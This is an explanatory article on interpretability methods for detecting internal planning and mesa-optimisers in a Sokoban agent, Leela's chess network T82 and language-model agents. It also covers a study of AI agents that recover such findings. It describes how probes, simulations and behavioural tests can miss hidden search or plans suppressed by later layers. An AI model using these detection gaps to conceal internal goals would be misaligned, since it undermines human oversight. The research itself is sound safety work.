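"Risks from Learned Optimization" also predicts that recurrence and memory will favour mesa-optimisers, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to compute. Penalties on computation time should have the opposite effect. The Sokoban agent has recurrence and memory, and T82 has neither. A screen based on architecture would therefore have ranked the Sokoban agent as more suspicious than T82 without considering its reward.

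A sensible screen would use these factors, along with the training signal and the source of any labels, to decide which networks to inspect first. Nobody knows how many planning networks it would miss, because researchers have examined only a few networks closely, often ones they suspected of planning.

### What the methods relied on

The basic tools work on both kinds of network. Jenner had expected to need new techniques for Leela, but the team mostly used activation patching and probes, which researchers also use on language models. The researchers' prior knowledge is harder to transfer. The last column of the table covers language-model agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or searching the web.

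| What helped the researchers | Sokoban agent | Leela's T82 | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules and goal | Simple rules and a fixed reward | The rules of chess | Varied tasks, often with loosely stated goals |
| Activations laid out like the board | A place for each square | A token for each square | A position for each piece of text |
| Concepts they could guess | The direction of the next push or step | The square where a later move lands | Unclear for most tasks |
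| A known continuation | The agent's later moves, and levels with two known routes | Puzzles with one winning line | Usually many reasonable ways to continue |

The board layout may be the most important of these, because researchers could use it to decide where to look for each part of a plan. In a language model, the plan for a task could be stored at any position in the text or spread over many. The rhyming experiments partly avoided this problem because a couplet has obvious places to look, such as the line break.

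A different problem arises when there is no known continuation to test for. Jenner first considered probing Leela for future board positions, but it wasn't clear what the probe should predict when several futures were plausible. The network might represent the most likely position, every plausible position, or the position that would follow each possible move. The choice of encoding also matters, because a linear probe may be able to read only one of two encodings that look equivalent to a person. These choices would be much harder for an agent that edits files and sends messages.

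Bush and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their three-step method should still be useful elsewhere. Researchers probe for concepts a plan would need, watch how the plan develops, and change it to see whether behaviour changes to match. But the first step depends on a good guess about which concepts to look for, and the third requires situations where researchers know what the altered plan should look like.

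Jenner and colleagues' method of selecting puzzles with a weaker network may transfer more easily. Jenner suggests using a smaller model to filter inputs for other kinds of network too, since the remaining inputs show what the larger model can do that the smaller one can't. This requires only a comparable weaker model and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. It would find unusual abilities more efficiently, but it wouldn't show how often the larger model relies on them.

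Taufeeque and colleagues automated part of their work by scoring each channel on how well it predicts moves at different distances into the future. This let them label the four additional networks without inspecting every channel. All of those networks had the same architecture and played the same game, so the method hasn't yet been tested on an unfamiliar kind of plan.

### When a probe finds nothing

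A probe can fail to find a plan because the network has none or because researchers probed for the wrong concepts. If Bush and colleagues had tested the Mini PacMan agent only for the concepts they used in Sokoban, they might have concluded that it didn't represent its future path.

Another Sokoban experiment shows how easily a general test can miss a plan. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four kinds of agent for 25 million steps each. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with learned models of the game. The other two were a DRC and IMPALA, a non-recurrent convolutional agent that the researchers classed as non-planning. They then trained separate networks to predict each agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

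For MuZero, the predictor's accuracy was 40% when it saw only the current board and action, and 87% when it also saw the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most. The activations of the DRC and IMPALA improved the predictions only moderately. Chung and colleagues note that these activations might contain plans, or might just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

Treating better predictions as a sign of planning would have made it hard to tell the DRC from IMPALA. Yet Bush and colleagues later found detailed plans in a DRC by probing for the right concepts. Their agent had trained ten times longer than Chung and colleagues' DRC, so the two aren't quite comparable. IMPALA's classification as a non-planning agent is also open to doubt, because Chung and colleagues based it on the training algorithm and on how such agents usually behave, without looking for plans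 inside the network. Bush and colleagues' preliminary evidence from a non-recurrent ResNet suggests that a network like IMPALA's could contain some planning too.

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The activations of the DRC and IMPALA didn't help with this, probably because the blue square didn't affect the reward, so training didn't teach the agents to represent it. MuZero's and Thinker's plans did help, because the researchers had trained the world models to predict the whole picture. This is a limitation for safety work, because even if an agent plans, its activations may contain little information about a side effect that people care about but that doesn't affect the reward.

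### Predicting actions by simulation

Researchers can sometimes predict what an agent will do without finding its plan. Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside each DRC and IMPALA agent, ran the agent inside it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. When the world model was accurate, these simulations improved predictions more than the plans of MuZero and Thinker did.

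They then made the world models less accurate by using a much smaller model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displaying the agent up to one square from its real position. Predictions of the agent's actions generally lost more accuracy when they relied on simulation than when they relied on explicit plans. In a poor simulation, an agent can encounter situations unlike anything in its training and behave in ways that it wouldn't in the real game. For predicting visits to the blue square, neither approach was consistently more robust.

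If an operator only needs to know an agent's next few moves, a good simulator may therefore be more useful than an explanation of how the agent works. But accurate simulators are rare outside games, and five steps is a short horizon for an agent whose plans can extend about 50. A simulation also shows what an agent does only in the situations someone thinks to simulate, so it wouldn't reveal what the agent would pursue if red and doors no longer appeared together, unless someone simulated that case.

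### When a mechanism doesn't decide the output

Finding a mechanism can mislead researchers too. In T82's forgotten puzzles, the network's look-ahead supports the right move, but later layers override it. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that identifying a circuit isn't enough to predict behaviour, and that a wrong answer doesn't prove the network lacks an ability. They point to similar findings in language models, where researchers can read a correct answer from the middle layers, but false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user lead the model to give a wrong one.

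Researchers looking for mesa-optimisers could find a working search that rarely affects what the network does. It would be more worrying if later layers usually suppressed the search's result, because behavioural tests might then miss a search that could still determine what the network does in an unfamiliar situation. Nobody has shown this happening with a dangerous goal. To find out how much a mechanism matters, researchers would have to remove it and count how often behaviour changes, on both ordinary and unusual inputs.

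### Using AI agents to look for plans

Detection depends heavily on guessing the right concepts, so it would help if AI systems could do some of the guessing. Du and Chung tested whether they could in October 2026, using the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues had studied. They gave a team of six AI agents the trained network and the game, and asked whether such networks form internal plans and how those plans guide behaviour. The team combined models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and worked without web access or human help.

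Du and Chung divided the original paper's results into 11 findings, of which four concerned probing, four concerned how the plans develop, and three concerned interventions. The team recovered an average of 8.33 findings (75.8%) over three runs. It did best on probing. It missed bidirectional planning and had more trouble using the probe results to change the Sokoban agent's behaviour, which is the step that shows whether a plan affects what the agent does.

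The way the agents organised their work strongly affected how many findings they recovered. Two other automated research systems recovered only 6% to 19%, apparently because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe early on and never overcame that mistake. Du and Chung's system had a supervising agent that discouraged the others from changing direction too soon, and it required regular reviews of the agents' work. Without these two features, it recovered 57.9% of the findings, and the results on interventions suffered most.

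In one case, an agent had been studying how the Sokoban network processes walls and corridors. A review prompted it to apply the same analysis to boxes, which have much more to do with planning. But the agents still spent a lot of effort on minor questions. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond the known findings, and scored three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5.

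The team's score of 75.8% may overstate how well such a team would do with an unfamiliar network. Bush and colleagues published their results about a year before the team's models came out, so the models may have learned about them in training. The other systems used the same models and scored poorly, which suggests that memory alone wasn't enough. The research question also told the agents what to look for, and researchers had already found plans in the network. Du and Chung didn't test the agents on a comparable network without plans, so we don't know how often the agents would wrongly report planning.
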